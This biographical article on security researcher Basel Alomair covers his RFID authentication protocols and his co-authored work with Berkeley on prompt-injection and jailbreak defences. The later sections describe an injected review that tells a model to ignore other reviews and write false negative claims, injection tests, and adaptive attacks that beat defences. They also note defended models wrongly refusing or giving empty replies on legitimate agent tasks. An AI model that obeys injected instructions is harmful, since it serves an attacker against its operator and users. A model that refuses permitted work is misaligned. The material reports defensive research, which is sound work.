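# Basel Alomair: from network security at the University of Washington to KACST and language-model security

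## Career, posts and the partnership with Berkeley

Basel Alomair, whose surname also appears as Al-Omair, is a Saudi researcher in computer and network security. He works at King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology (KACST), the Saudi state research organisation in Riyadh. He earned his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2011 for work on radio tags and message authentication. Since 2023 he has co-written papers with David Wagner's group at the University of California, Berkeley, on attacks against language models, the programs behind chatbots.

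Moving from network security to language-model security is a smaller change than it looks. A language model that reads web pages, emails or customer reviews takes in text from strangers, some of whom want to control what it does next. Security researchers dealt with hostile input long before chatbots existed. In SQL injection, for instance, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for a name, and the database runs them.

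### Education and posts

Nearly all the dates in Alomair's career come from one newspaper profile, Arab News' *Basel Al-Omair, founding director of KACST’s National Center for Cybersecurity Technologies* (2020). It lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from King Saud University (1998) and two master's degrees from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, in electrical and computer engineering (2003) and in computer science (no year given). He received his doctorate in information security and cryptology from the University of Washington in 2011.

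Other sources confirm Alomair's years at Washington. A UW ECE news item from February 2010, *Basel Alomair wins William C. Carter Award*, describes Alomair as a doctoral student of Radha Poovendran in the Network Security Lab, Poovendran's research group in electrical engineering. The award is for graduate research in dependable computing. Neurotree's *Basel Alomair, Ph.D*, an entry in an online family tree of academic supervisors and their students, also lists Poovendran as supervisor, with the year 2011.

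Alomair then spent four years at the Technology Control Company, first as an information security consultant (March 2012 to December 2013) and then as information security officer (until March 2016). While working there, he became an adjunct professor of electrical engineering at King Saud University in January 2013, and an affiliate professor at the University of Washington and co-director of the Network Security Lab in July 2014. His association with KACST's National Center for Cybersecurity Technologies, where he was founding director, began in January 2017. Arab News also lists smaller appointments at three other Saudi universities. He joined Al-Faisal University's advisory board in June 2018 and took an adjunct chair in software engineering there in January 2019. He joined Al-Yamamah University's board in June 2019, and he held an undated adjunct post in computer science at Al-Imam Muhammad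 Ibn Saud Islamic University.

The newspaper is the only source for Alomair's co-directorship in Washington. Poovendran's biography at UW ECE calls Poovendran the lab's founding director and does not mention Alomair, though a short biography of one professor would not necessarily name a colleague. Alomair's publication record does not confirm the title, but it makes a continuing working link with his old lab likely. Neurotree, which uses matching software that can make mistakes, attributes ten papers from 2016 to 2019 to him. Six concern the control of networks, such as which nodes to steer so that the rest follow, or how to contain several viruses spreading at once. Two of those six use submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns, and Poovendran co-wrote a book on submodularity in networked systems. The other four papers deal with secrecy in wireless transmission.

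It is less clear which of these posts Alomair still holds. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lists him at KACST, with a KACST email address, and its revised text cites work from October 2025, so he was probably still there late that year. The listing doesn't give his job title or mention the cybersecurity centre, so "founding director" is a safe description of his position only as of September 2020.

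### KACST and the messaging app

The National Center for Cybersecurity Technologies is the part of KACST that works on security technology. There is little public information about its work. The only specific project in the 2020 profile is a messaging app, which Arab News presented as a secure Saudi alternative to WhatsApp for protecting confidential data. The profile credits the app to a team of Saudi engineers and researchers at KACST but does not specify whether they belonged to Alomair's centre.

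Alomair justified the app by saying that it would be "free from external servers controlled by foreign agencies", and that this would keep messages confidential. Whoever runs a messaging server can at least record who writes to whom and when, so moving the servers to Saudi Arabia transfers that power from a foreign operator to a domestic one. Keeping the contents of messages from the operator as well requires encryption between the users' phones, and the profile gives no detail on that. It also doesn't give the app's name or release date. The profile is evidence that KACST was building such an app in September 2020, but not that anyone ever used it.

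KACST has continued to seek partners in domestic security technology. In February 2025, Cyberani (2025), a digital company owned by the oil producer Aramco, announced an agreement with KACST to set up a joint centre for national cybersecurity technologies and services. The announcement does not name Alomair.

### The link with David Wagner's group

David Wagner, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, has worked on cryptography, software security and electronic voting, and co-designed a finalist for the Advanced Encryption Standard, according to CITRIS's *Professor David Wagner*. His biography on the security news site Dark Reading, *David Wagner*, lists security for generative AI among his current subjects.

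The evidence for Alomair's link with the group is shared papers and funding. *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way of training a model for a single task so that it resists prompt injection, the attack defined below. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) presented a detector for the same attack. Each paper has two equal first authors, one from Berkeley and one from KACST: Julien Piet and Maha Alrashed for *Jatmo*, and Dennis Jacob and Hend Alzahrani for *PromptShield*. First authors in this field usually do the largest share of the work, so KACST seems to have supplied working researchers as well as money. Alomair is listed second to last on both papers, just before Wagner. Senior researchers often take those places, but the order of names does not show what Alomair himself contributed.

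Two more joint papers followed in 2025. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Alomair and Alrashed are the KACST authors. The team collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month alone. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% because attackers had changed their wording. Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, cut the misses from 4% to 0.3%, while false alarms stayed at 0.1% of harmless requests.

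The other paper, on privilege separation, places Alomair at KACST in 2025. Its second author, Emad Alghamdi, works at HUMAIN, also in Riyadh. Jacob and colleagues split an AI agent, a model that can take actions through software tools, into two parts. The first part reads untrusted text but cannot act. The second takes the actions, and receives from the first only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry a command. In tests on a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent, the share of successful injections fell to zero. The shopping and calendar agents did their jobs as well as before, but the bug-fixing agent fixed 45.0% of the bugs, against 68.3% without the defence, because a bug report is much less useful when its wording cannot be passed on.

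*Jatmo*, by Piet and colleagues, and *PromptShield*, by Jacob and colleagues, acknowledge support from a KACST-UCB (UC Berkeley) Joint Center on Cybersecurity. *DiverseVul*, which introduced a dataset of flawed source code in April 2023, instead credits a "joint KACST - UC Berkeley Center of Excellence for Secure Computing", and the privilege-separation paper of September 2025 uses almost the same wording. A simple change of name does not explain the difference, because the "Center of Excellence" name appears both before and after the other. The two names may refer to one center, or KACST and Berkeley may have had two.

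Whichever it is, Saudi money was reaching security research at Berkeley about eight months before *Jatmo* appeared. The acknowledgments do not show when the centre began, who directs it or how much it pays, and they list no role for Alomair in running it. They are also not evidence that the centre started the collaboration.

KACST was one of eight backers acknowledged in *Jatmo*. The others included OpenAI, Google, IBM, the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security. Wagner has also had other partners in the same area. In *Defending Against a Digital Threat*, Colwell describes a project on AI and cybersecurity that Wagner led across the Berkeley, Davis and Santa Barbara campuses of the University of California.

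### Prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a great deal of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. Its first form, the base model, only continues text, so it may well respond to a request to summarise some reviews by writing another review. Developers therefore usually add a second stage, instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow instructions in its input, so that it writes the summary instead.

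Instruction tuning made it easy to build LLM-integrated applications, which send a language model a fixed instruction together with outside data and then use the reply. Piet and colleagues give the example of an online shop, modelled on Amazon's review summaries. The shop's developer writes the instruction once, telling the model to summarise all customer reviews of a product in a single paragraph. Each time the feature runs, the software adds the current reviews after the instruction and sends both to the model as one piece of text. If P is the instruction, D the data and M the model, the shop displays M(P + D). The developer, who is trustworthy, controls P, but anyone with a customer account can write part of D.

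Suppose a shop uses a language model to summarize product reviews, and a competitor posts a review containing the word "Summary:" and a plausible paragraph about mixed opinions, as though the model had already finished its job. The competitor then adds an instruction to ignore the other reviews and write that the product is absolutely terrible and that all ten reviews are negative. The model has learned to follow instructions in its input, and if it obeys this one, shoppers will read the competitor's words under the shop's name.

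This is prompt injection, in which text hidden in the data makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the application's. The attacker doesn't need access to the shop's software, and doesn't need to know the wording of P or which model the shop uses. Putting a label such as "DATA:" in front of the reviews does not reliably help, because the model may still follow instructions that come after it. Piet and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model carries out the injected instruction. They don't count a garbled or missing summary, since someone who controls the data could spoil the summary anyway by deleting the reviews. OWASP, which ranks software security weaknesses, puts prompt injection first on its list for LLM-integrated applications.

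Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in its target. The competitor's review doesn't ask the model for anything its safety training forbids. A sentence calling a product terrible is harmless in itself, and the damage comes from letting a competitor dictate it. Jacob and colleagues distinguish the two attacks for this reason in *PromptShield*. In *Jatmo*, Piet and colleagues define prompt injection a little differently. They also count it as prompt injection, of a direct kind, when a user talks a chatbot out of rules its owner wrote into the prompt, but not when the rules came from training. The planted review is indirect prompt injection because it reaches the model through material that the application fetches.

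A competitor could also post an ordinary fake review claiming that the product broke on the first day. That might make the summary less favourable too, but the model would still be doing the task the shop gave it, only with false information. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their definition of prompt injection and acknowledge that their privilege-separation defence does not stop it.

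## Doctoral research on radio tags and message authentication

Alomair's doctoral research included work on RFID tags, cheap chips that identify objects by radio when a reader queries them. Unlike a barcode, a tag works without a line of sight, so a stranger with a reader can query the tag in someone's jacket without the wearer noticing. If the tag always sends the same number, the stranger can recognise the jacket, and therefore the wearer, the next time it comes within range. Alomair and Poovendran (2010), in *Privacy versus Scalability in Radio Frequency Identification Systems*, point out that an eavesdropper could also copy the number onto another tag and use it to get through a locked door.

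The tag could disguise its number differently each time. Public-key encryption would make this easy, because each tag could mix its number with fresh random digits and encrypt the result so that only the reader could decrypt it. But public-key circuits are large, and they use 1,000 to 2,000 microjoules per bit, compared with 20 to 30 for ciphers that use a shared secret key. Alomair and Poovendran also expected retailers to choose cheaper tags over more secure ones, since a 10-cent tag adds 20% to the cost of a 50-cent item.

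Cheap tags therefore have to share secret keys with the reader, and each tag needs its own key, because otherwise a thief who opened one tag would have the key to all of them. But the reader then needs the right key to identify a tag, and it has to identify the tag to pick the right key.

### Searching a million tags

The simplest solution is for the reader to try every ID in its database. The reader sends a random number r₁. The tag picks another, r₂, and replies with r₂ and h(ID, r₁, r₂), where h is a hash function, whose output nobody can feasibly turn back into its input. The reader computes the same hash for each ID until one matches. With a million tags, that takes 500,000 hashes on average. A false reply requires all million hashes, so an attacker can keep readers busy by sending false replies.

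Molnar and Wagner (apparently the David Wagner who later became Alomair's co-author at Berkeley) proposed a faster search in 2004. They placed the tags at the ends of a branching tree and gave each branch a secret key. Each tag stores the keys on the path from the root to its position. In a binary tree, the reader tries two keys at the first fork, learns which half of the tree the tag is in, and repeats this at the next fork. About 20 steps are enough for a million tags, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. However, each tag has to store about 20 keys and take part in about 20 exchanges over a crowded radio channel.

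The shared keys also mean that a captured tag puts the others at risk. Half of all tags share its first key, a quarter share its first two, and so on. An attacker who extracts these keys can test them against other tags' replies and narrow down where each tag sits in the tree. According to an earlier analysis cited in the paper on Alomair's own protocol, capturing 20 tags out of 2²⁰ lets the attacker identify the others with an average probability close to one.

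In *Scalable RFID Systems*, Alomair, Clark and colleagues replaced the search with a lookup. The database holds a table, computed in advance, of every reply a tag might send, and the reader uses the reply it receives as an address in that table. Identifying a tag takes the same amount of work whether the system has a thousand tags or a million. They presented the protocol at a conference in 2010 and published a longer journal version in 2012.

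Some earlier protocols already allowed fast lookup by giving each tag a temporary name and replacing it after every successful reading. But such a tag keeps sending the same name until a genuine reader changes it, so a stranger who queries it twice can recognise it. In their two-author technical report, *Scalable RFID Systems*, Alomair and Poovendran called their protocol the first with shared keys to combine privacy and constant-time identification. The journal version drops the word "first" and discusses a 2009 attempt by Song and Mitchell, in which other researchers had found serious flaws.

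### The protocol, message by message

Each tag stores a secret temporary name, or pseudonym, ψ; a secret key k; and a counter c, which starts at zero. In the journal version, a reading goes as follows:

1. The reader sends a fresh random number r.
2. The tag sends back h(ψ, c) and r̃ = h(0, ψ, c, k, r), then adds one to its counter.
3. The reader looks up h(ψ, c) in the database, which supplies the tag's pseudonym and key along with an unused pseudonym ψ′. It uses r̃ to check that the tag really holds k.
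4. The reader sends h(1, ψ, k, r̃) ⊕ ψ′ and h(2, ψ′, k, r̃). The symbol ⊕ stands for a bitwise operation that hides ψ′ from anyone who cannot compute the hash beside it.
5. The tag recovers ψ′ and uses the other value to check that it came unaltered from a genuine reader. It then adopts ψ′, replaces k with h(k) and resets its counter to zero.

The counter keeps an outsider from getting the same reply twice. If an outsider without the keys queries the tag, step 5 fails and the pseudonym stays the same, but the counter still increases by one. The next reply is h(ψ, c + 1), which an outsider cannot connect with h(ψ, c). The tag needs only a simple register for this, not a random number generator.

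### The database and its price

Before any reader queries a tag, the system's designer draws N random pseudonyms, more than there are tags, so that some are always free. The database computes the hash h(ψ, c) for every pseudonym ψ and each of the C possible counter values c. In the paper's example of a million tags, two million pseudonyms and a million counter values require two trillion hashes.

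The complete replies are too long to use as addresses, because a table with one entry for each possible 128-bit reply would need about 4 × 10²⁸ gigabytes. The database therefore uses only the first n bits, where n = ⌈log₂(NC)⌉, or 41 bits in the example. Each of the 2⁴¹ entries in this index points to a short list of the complete replies that begin with that entry's bits, and each reply on the list points to a tag's record.

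The lists stay short because the index has about as many places as there are replies. If the hash function spreads the replies evenly, the chance that a place holds exactly k of them is about 1/(e·k!). About 37% of places are empty, about 37% hold one reply, and the average is one. A genuine tag's reply always leads to a list with at least one entry, so the lists the reader searches have about two entries on average. That average doesn't grow with the number of tags either.

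When a tag's pseudonym changes, the database moves the tag's details from the record for the old pseudonym to the record for the new one. This avoids redirecting a million pointers, one for each counter value. If an attacker blocks the last message, the database will have changed the pseudonym but the tag will not. The database therefore keeps the details under both pseudonyms until the tag's next reply shows which one it holds.

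This speed requires a great deal of storage. Alomair and colleagues put the index at under 12 terabytes, which they considered practical even for personal use. Martin (2013), in *Privacy in RFID Systems*, objected that this figure leaves out the lists. Using the paper's second example, with a billion tags and a thousand counter values, Martin estimated 19 to 28 terabytes for the lists and 31 to 40 in total. Even that total is low for the design as described, because Martin allowed only 41 bits for each stored reply. Those bits are just enough for the address, and replies on the same list need extra bits to tell them apart.

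Martin also noticed that the list entries described in the 2010 paper left out the counter value, which the reader needs to check r̃. The journal version still describes only two fields, a reply and a pointer. The omission is easy to repair, and Martin suggested saving space at the same time by storing the counter and the pointer but not the reply. The reader would then have to compute an extra hash or two when a list has several entries. In Martin's example, this cuts the lists from 28 terabytes to 14.

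### Privacy claims and their limits

Alomair and colleagues prove three privacy properties. An attacker cannot link a tag's replies before a successful reading to its replies afterwards. Someone who captures a tag and extracts its secrets cannot recognise its replies from before its last successful reading. An attacker who queries a tag fewer than C times in a row, without a genuine reader present, cannot track it. The proofs assume that nobody can reverse the hash function or predict its outputs, and that the connection between reader and database is secure. They do not cover an attacker who recognises a chip by the physical peculiarities of its radio signal.

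The limit of C queries matters because the counter eventually returns to zero and the replies repeat. At about 4 milliseconds per reply, a million queries take 67 minutes, but a thousand take 4 seconds. The paper's two examples need the same size of index, so the billion-tag system supports more tags but has much weaker privacy. Alomair and colleagues acknowledge that 4 seconds is not enough and suggest that tags reply more slowly after repeated failures. With a delay that rises to one second, a thousand queries take about 17 minutes and a million take more than 11 days. A tag could also lock itself when it reaches the limit, though a stranger could then disable it on purpose.

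Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy-friendly authentication in RFID systems*, announced attacks on the protocol, which they called CTI. One of them, Xavier Carpent, gave the details in a doctoral thesis, *RFID Authentication and Time-Memory Trade-offs* (2015), and argued that the query limit is a real weakness for tags that genuine readers rarely see, such as those in passports or in tickets kept as souvenirs. An attacker who once recorded all C replies could track such a tag until its next genuine reading. Alomair and colleagues had already stated the limit, so the disagreement is over where it is acceptable. It is a much more serious problem for a passport that is rarely read than for warehouse stock that is scanned every day.

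In Carpent's other attack, the attacker repeatedly presents a captured tag to genuine readers and collects a new pseudonym each time. When another tag later receives one of those pseudonyms, the attacker can recognise its replies. Alomair and colleagues had analysed this attack too. After q readings, the chance that the attacker can tell two tags apart is 1 − ((N − 1)/N)²ᵠ, or roughly 2q/N. They concluded that an attacker would need about a million readings to reach a chance of 0.1%.

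That reassuring figure comes from the billion-tag example, where N is two billion. In the million-tag example, N is two million, and a thousand readings are enough. Carpent used this smaller N and also got 0.1%. The chance is small for any particular target, but once the thousand stolen pseudonyms were back in circulation, about 500 of the million tags would carry one.

The 2012 paper proposes two defences. The database could record the times of each tag's last few readings and flag a tag that appears suspiciously often. Carpent replied that an attacker could avoid being flagged by going slowly. The database could also replace its unused pseudonyms from time to time, so that stolen ones go out of date. Carpent's analysis doesn't address this second defence, which works best against the slow attack Carpent described. But it takes a lot of computation. Replacing all the unused pseudonyms in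 the million-tag example requires a trillion new hashes, half as many as the original set-up.

Carpent preferred protocols in which the tag replaces its secret with a hash of it after every query, because they need less storage and, in Carpent's assessment, protect privacy better. Unlike Alomair's protocol, several of these allow a stranger to make a tag unrecognisable to genuine readers by querying it too many times.

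The protocol was also credited by Martin with resisting a timing attack, which its designers had not set out to prevent. When a reader searches a list from the top, it recognises some tags sooner than others, and an attacker can use the delay to tell them apart. The protocol avoids this because its lookup takes the same time for every tag. Alomair and colleagues report that a 2010 study by Avoine, Coisel and Martin rated it the best protocol to date for efficiency and security.

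### The Carter Award and the thesis

Alomair won the IEEE/IFIP William C. Carter Award for the paper in February 2010, before the conference. UW ECE describes it as one of the most important awards in dependable computing. The IEEE Technical Committee on Fault-Tolerant Computing and an IFIP working group on dependable computing had presented it every year since 1997. It goes to one person for a significant contribution made through dissertation research, so Alomair received it alone although the paper has four authors. The journal biography lists a 2011 Outstanding Research Award from his department. It also lists him as an assistant research professor at KACST, so his link with KACST began years before his 2017 association with its cybersecurity centre.

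Neurotree lists his thesis as *Towards Authenticated and Private Computer and Wireless Communications*. The Carter Award links the thesis to his work on tag privacy. Authentication, the title's other subject, means checking that a message comes from someone who holds the right secret and that nobody has altered it on the way. The tag protocol does this with the value r̃ = h(0, ψ, c, k, r). An attacker cannot compute r̃ without k, and replaying an old reply fails because the reader chooses a new r each time.

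Alomair had earlier worked on tag authentication with Loukas Lazos and Poovendran. The constant-time paper takes its definition of secure two-way authentication from their *Securing Low-cost RFID Systems* (2010). Under that definition, the messages must reveal nothing about the secrets, a tampered-with exchange must have only a negligible chance of being accepted, and an honest exchange must always succeed.

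That earlier work aimed at unconditional security, which holds however much computing power the attacker has. The constant-time protocol is secure only if its hash function is hard to break, but it protects tags from strangers who query them. Alomair and colleagues list the earlier design among those that lack this protection, because its tags repeat their responses between successful readings.

### Wireless secrecy and network control, to 2019

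Two of the later papers that Neurotree attributes to Alomair, from 2016 and 2017, deal with secret-key agreement over wireless channels. Two radios can measure the random fading of the signal between them and turn it into a shared key. An eavesdropper elsewhere cannot easily reproduce the key, because the signal fades differently there. The tag protocol, by contrast, assumes that both sides already share a key. The control papers have a closer personal link to the doctoral work through Andrew Clark, a fellow doctoral student in the Network Security Lab and co-author of the tag protocol, who is first author of five of them. One, written with Bushnell and others in 2017, concerns the choice of input nodes, which are the nodes an operator controls directly. It uses submodularity, or diminishing returns, which here means that adding a node v to a small set A increases the value f at least as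 much as adding it to a larger set B that contains A: f(A ∪ {v}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {v}) − f(B). This is useful because trying every combination of nodes quickly becomes impossible. If f also never falls when a node is added, and the operator can choose only a fixed number of nodes, picking the most helpful one at each step is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible value.

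## Jatmo: training a model for one task to resist prompt injection

Jatmo is a method of training a language model to do only one task, so that it is unlikely to follow instructions hidden in its data. The name stands for "jack of all trades, master of one". Piet and colleagues released the paper in December 2023 and presented it the next year at ESORICS, a European security conference. As far as they knew, it was the first effective defence against prompt injection. They tested it only on OpenAI models available in 2023, which newer ones have since replaced.

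### Why models obey their data

Piet and colleagues argue that prompt injection works because the model receives the developer's instruction and outside data in the same input, and because instruction tuning teaches it to follow instructions anywhere in that input.

The shared channel is a much older weakness than language models. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) trace it to early payphones, which signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2,600 Hz tone down the same line as the caller's voice. A phone hacker known as Captain Crunch realised that playing this tone into the handset gave free calls. A toy whistle found in some boxes of Cap'n Crunch cereal produced the exact tone. The trick stopped working once control signals had a separate channel.

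Databases had the same flaw, and the accepted fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___", and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command.

Piet and colleagues took this as their model. They acknowledge that a rigid interface conflicts with the flexibility of language models, which accept any mixture of instruction and data, but argue that most applications don't need that flexibility. An online shop that summarises reviews, for example, gives the same instruction every time, so the instruction does not have to be in the input.

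*Jatmo* considers two more familiar defenses and finds both inadequate. Filtering out suspicious phrases fails because there are too many ways to phrase an instruction. Checking the model's reply works when the reply must follow a strict format, but not when it is a summary of the reviews, because a false summary looks just like a true one.

### The method

Jatmo uses two models: an ordinary instruction-tuned one, M, which acts as the teacher, and a base model. For an application with instruction P, the method has four steps:

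1. The developer collects sample inputs Dᵢ, such as sets of product reviews, that no attacker has tampered with.
2. The teacher answers each one in the usual way, which gives Rᵢ = M(P + Dᵢ).
3. The developer fine-tunes the base model on the pairs (Dᵢ, Rᵢ). The result is a new model F, trained so that F(Dᵢ) = Rᵢ.
4. The application then runs F(D) wherever it used to run M(P + D).

The teacher is vulnerable to prompt injection, but this is harmless because it processes only the clean samples. The training pairs omit the instruction P, so F learns to turn reviews into summaries without a request for a summary in its input. The application also sends F only data. Because F never receives the developer's instruction, an attacker can't make F repeat it.

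Starting from a base model deals with the other cause. Piet and colleagues expected that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model would not work, since such a model would already be able to carry out many other tasks. The trend was to offer only instruction-tuned models for fine-tuning, and they urged AI companies to keep offering base models too.

A developer with no sample inputs can use GPT-4 to generate them. Given the instruction, GPT-4 writes ten inputs, then hundreds more, each guided by one of the ten chosen at random. This keeps the structure consistent while the content varies. A final step puts all the inputs into the same format, and the teacher supplies the answers as before.

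When GPT-4 generated inputs from the instruction alone, it tended to pick generic subjects such as a kitchen blender, and its news articles did not look much like real ones. Giving it one real example largely solved the problem. Models trained on 800 synthetic inputs based on one real example came within 4% of the teacher's quality. Synthetic data was still less varied than real data, and models needed about twice as much of it to perform equally well.

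### What the tests measured

Piet and colleagues tested Jatmo on seven tasks: summarising code, product reviews and news articles; translating English into French; judging whether film reviews were positive; detecting toxic comments; and scoring how similar two sentences were. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and davinci-002 as the base model. Each task used at most 400 training examples, and review summarisation needed only ten.

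The Jatmo models' quality was within 2% of the teacher's on every task. For the three tasks with a correct answer, quality meant accuracy. For the other four, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the replies from 0 to 100. Because it was also the teacher, it may have given higher scores to replies that resembled its own.

The team used ten general-purpose injections from HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking language models, and wrote three more for each task. They placed each of the 13 injections at the start, at the end, and at a random point in the middle of every test input, which made 39 attacks per input. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of the most effective injection for each task and position.

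| Task | GPT-3.5-Turbo, start | GPT-3.5-Turbo, middle | GPT-3.5-Turbo, end | Jatmo, worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summarisation | 98 | 12 | 96 | 0 |
| Sentiment analysis | 100 | 89 | 99 | 0 |
| Review summarisation | 98 | 93 | 100 | 2 |
| Translation | 100 | 52 | 100 | 0 |
| News summarisation | 99 | 71 | 100 | 1 |
| Toxicity detection | 89 | 84 | 85 | 0 |
| Sentence similarity | 99 | not tested | 100 | 0 |
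| Average | 97.6 | 66.8 | 97.1 | |

The paper reports that the best attacks succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against Jatmo. The 87% is the mean of the three averages in the bottom row (97.6, 66.8 and 97.1). That rate is for an attacker who already knows which injection works best for each task and position, so a typical injection would have done worse.

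Piet and colleagues say that the measure behind Jatmo's figure tends to underestimate successful attacks. The injections told the model to print the word "HACKED", and an attack counted as a success only if the reply contained nothing else. A reply with "HACKED" followed by a proper summary counted as a failure, even though the injection had altered the output. They checked the replies by hand for one task, news summarisation, and found four partial successes in 3,900 attempts. Two of those replies printed the word and then did the real task, and two were nonsense that included the word. The success rate is still very low when these are included.

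The choice of attacks is a bigger limitation. The team selected the ten competition injections because they worked best on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the tests show that attacks which beat an ordinary model mostly fail against Jatmo. They provide much less evidence about how Jatmo would fare against an attacker who studies a Jatmo model and designs an injection for it.

### How immune is it?

Piet and colleagues repeatedly describe their models as immune to prompt injection, but in their discussion of limitations they acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks might exist.

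Suri and McCrae (2025) looked for such attacks in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. They trained three small open models in the Jatmo style to summarise beauty product reviews, then attacked them with a modified version of HouYi, a program that generates and refines injections. Jatmo made attacks much less likely to succeed but did not stop them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned on the same data, remained highly vulnerable, which supports the original team's view that the method needs a base model.

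Suri and McCrae's explanation is that base models have learned more about following instructions than Jatmo assumes. Their training text includes tutorials and programming forums, where requests are often followed by someone carrying them out. A model that learns to continue such text also learns, to some extent, to follow requests.

Their results are not directly comparable with the original ones. They tested a single task and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's word appeared at the end of an otherwise normal summary. Piet and colleagues would have counted that as a failed attack. They also report that models that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack, but four models are too few to establish a pattern. Still, the study shows that the method does not always make a model immune.

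David C objects to the database analogy itself in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database handles commands and values differently by design, while a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Training can make the model less likely to act on an instruction in the data, but nothing in its design prevents this, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

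Jatmo comes closer than most defences to separating instructions from data, because F's input contains no developer instruction for the data to override. But F still predicts its reply from whatever the attacker wrote. A parameterised query is safe because of how the database works, whereas Jatmo relies on F not having learned to follow instructions in its input, and only testing can show how far that is true.

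Jatmo needs a separate model for every instruction, so an application with twenty prompts needs twenty models, each with an initial training cost. Once trained, a model runs at normal speed, and a small one may be cheaper than the general-purpose model it replaces. The method doesn't work for chatbots, because their users give a new instruction each time. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues consider fine-tuning a model for individual applications too burdensome for companies that host other people's applications.

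### StruQ and SecAlign: one model for many tasks

The Berkeley group then kept the separation but dropped the restriction to one task in *StruQ*, short for "structured queries". Sizhe Chen, Julien Piet, Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner, who had all worked on Jatmo, wrote the paper. Alomair did not co-write it or its successor, *SecAlign*.

In StruQ, the application supplies the instruction and the data separately. Ordinary software deletes any copies of StruQ's reserved markers from the data. It repeats this until none are left, because deleting one marker can bring the text on either side together to form another. It then joins the instruction and data with the markers, so an attacker can't forge the boundary between them.

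The model also has to learn to follow instructions before the boundary and ignore those after it. Chen and colleagues taught it this with a standard set of instruction-tuning examples. They left half of the examples unchanged. In most of the rest, they added a second instruction to the data, sometimes after a fake answer to the first, but kept the correct reply the same.

On the Llama-7B model, StruQ reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks to at most 1%, with no measurable loss of quality. It was less effective against computer-optimised attacks. The success rate fell from 97% to 9% for attacks in which a second language model writes and improves the injection, but only from 97% to 58% for attacks that use the target model's internal calculations to search for an effective string of characters.

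Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *SecAlign*. If x is an input containing an injection and y⁺ is the correct reply, StruQ's training minimises −log p(y⁺ | x), which makes the correct reply more likely. It does not directly make y⁻, the reply the attacker wants, less likely. A language model has so many possible replies that both can become more likely at once.

SecAlign trains on both replies. It uses direct preference optimisation, a technique that developers also use to make models prefer polite or harmless answers, and minimises

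−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability before this training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The expression gets smaller as the gap between the two replies widens, so training moves the model towards the right answer and away from the attacker's.

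Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025) report in *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* that, on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the most successful attack worked 8% of the time against SecAlign and 45% against StruQ. SecAlign also preserved the model's score on a general test of usefulness, while StruQ lowered it by 4.5%.

### Training-based defences in 2026

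In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to larger models and found that it made them much worse at acting as agents, which is where prompt injection does the most damage. In one example, a user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply.

This happened because every practice injection in SecAlign's training came at the end of the data, which taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last. In the rent example, that was the user's request. Chen and colleagues moved about half of the practice injections to the beginning. They also replaced the training answers, which an old OpenAI model had written, with answers from the model they were about to train. In a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, moving the injections raised the share of completed tasks on AgentDojo, a test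 of tool-using agents, from 15.5% to 84.5%. The undefended model completed 59.8%. Injections succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%.

Other defenses can also lead models to learn shortcuts like this. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, a January 2026 paper, links defensive training to false refusals and poorer performance on harmless inputs. A defended model may react to how an attack usually looks without learning whose instructions to follow.

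Meta-SecAlign was the leading fine-tuning defence in 2026. *LocalAlign* (2026), which set out to improve on it in May, calls it the state of the art among such defences, and *LongPIBench* (2026) reported in August that this was the general view. But it has not solved prompt injection, and Chen and colleagues themselves describe it as an initial step. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including Jatmo co-author Sitawarin, broke twelve defences, among them StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, with attacks adapted to each. In September 2026, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign stopped every injection meant to take effect immediately, but not all of those meant to take effect later in the conversation.

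### Restricting what reaches an agent

Alomair's later work on privilege separation leaves the model as it is and restricts what it can read. In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, the September 2025 version of the privilege-separation paper by Dennis Jacob, Emad Alghamdi, Zhanhao Hu, Alomair and Wagner, one model reads untrusted text and a second one acts. The team objects that fine-tuning offers no guarantee and that only a model's provider can apply it, which the companies behind the leading proprietary models had not done to the same standard.

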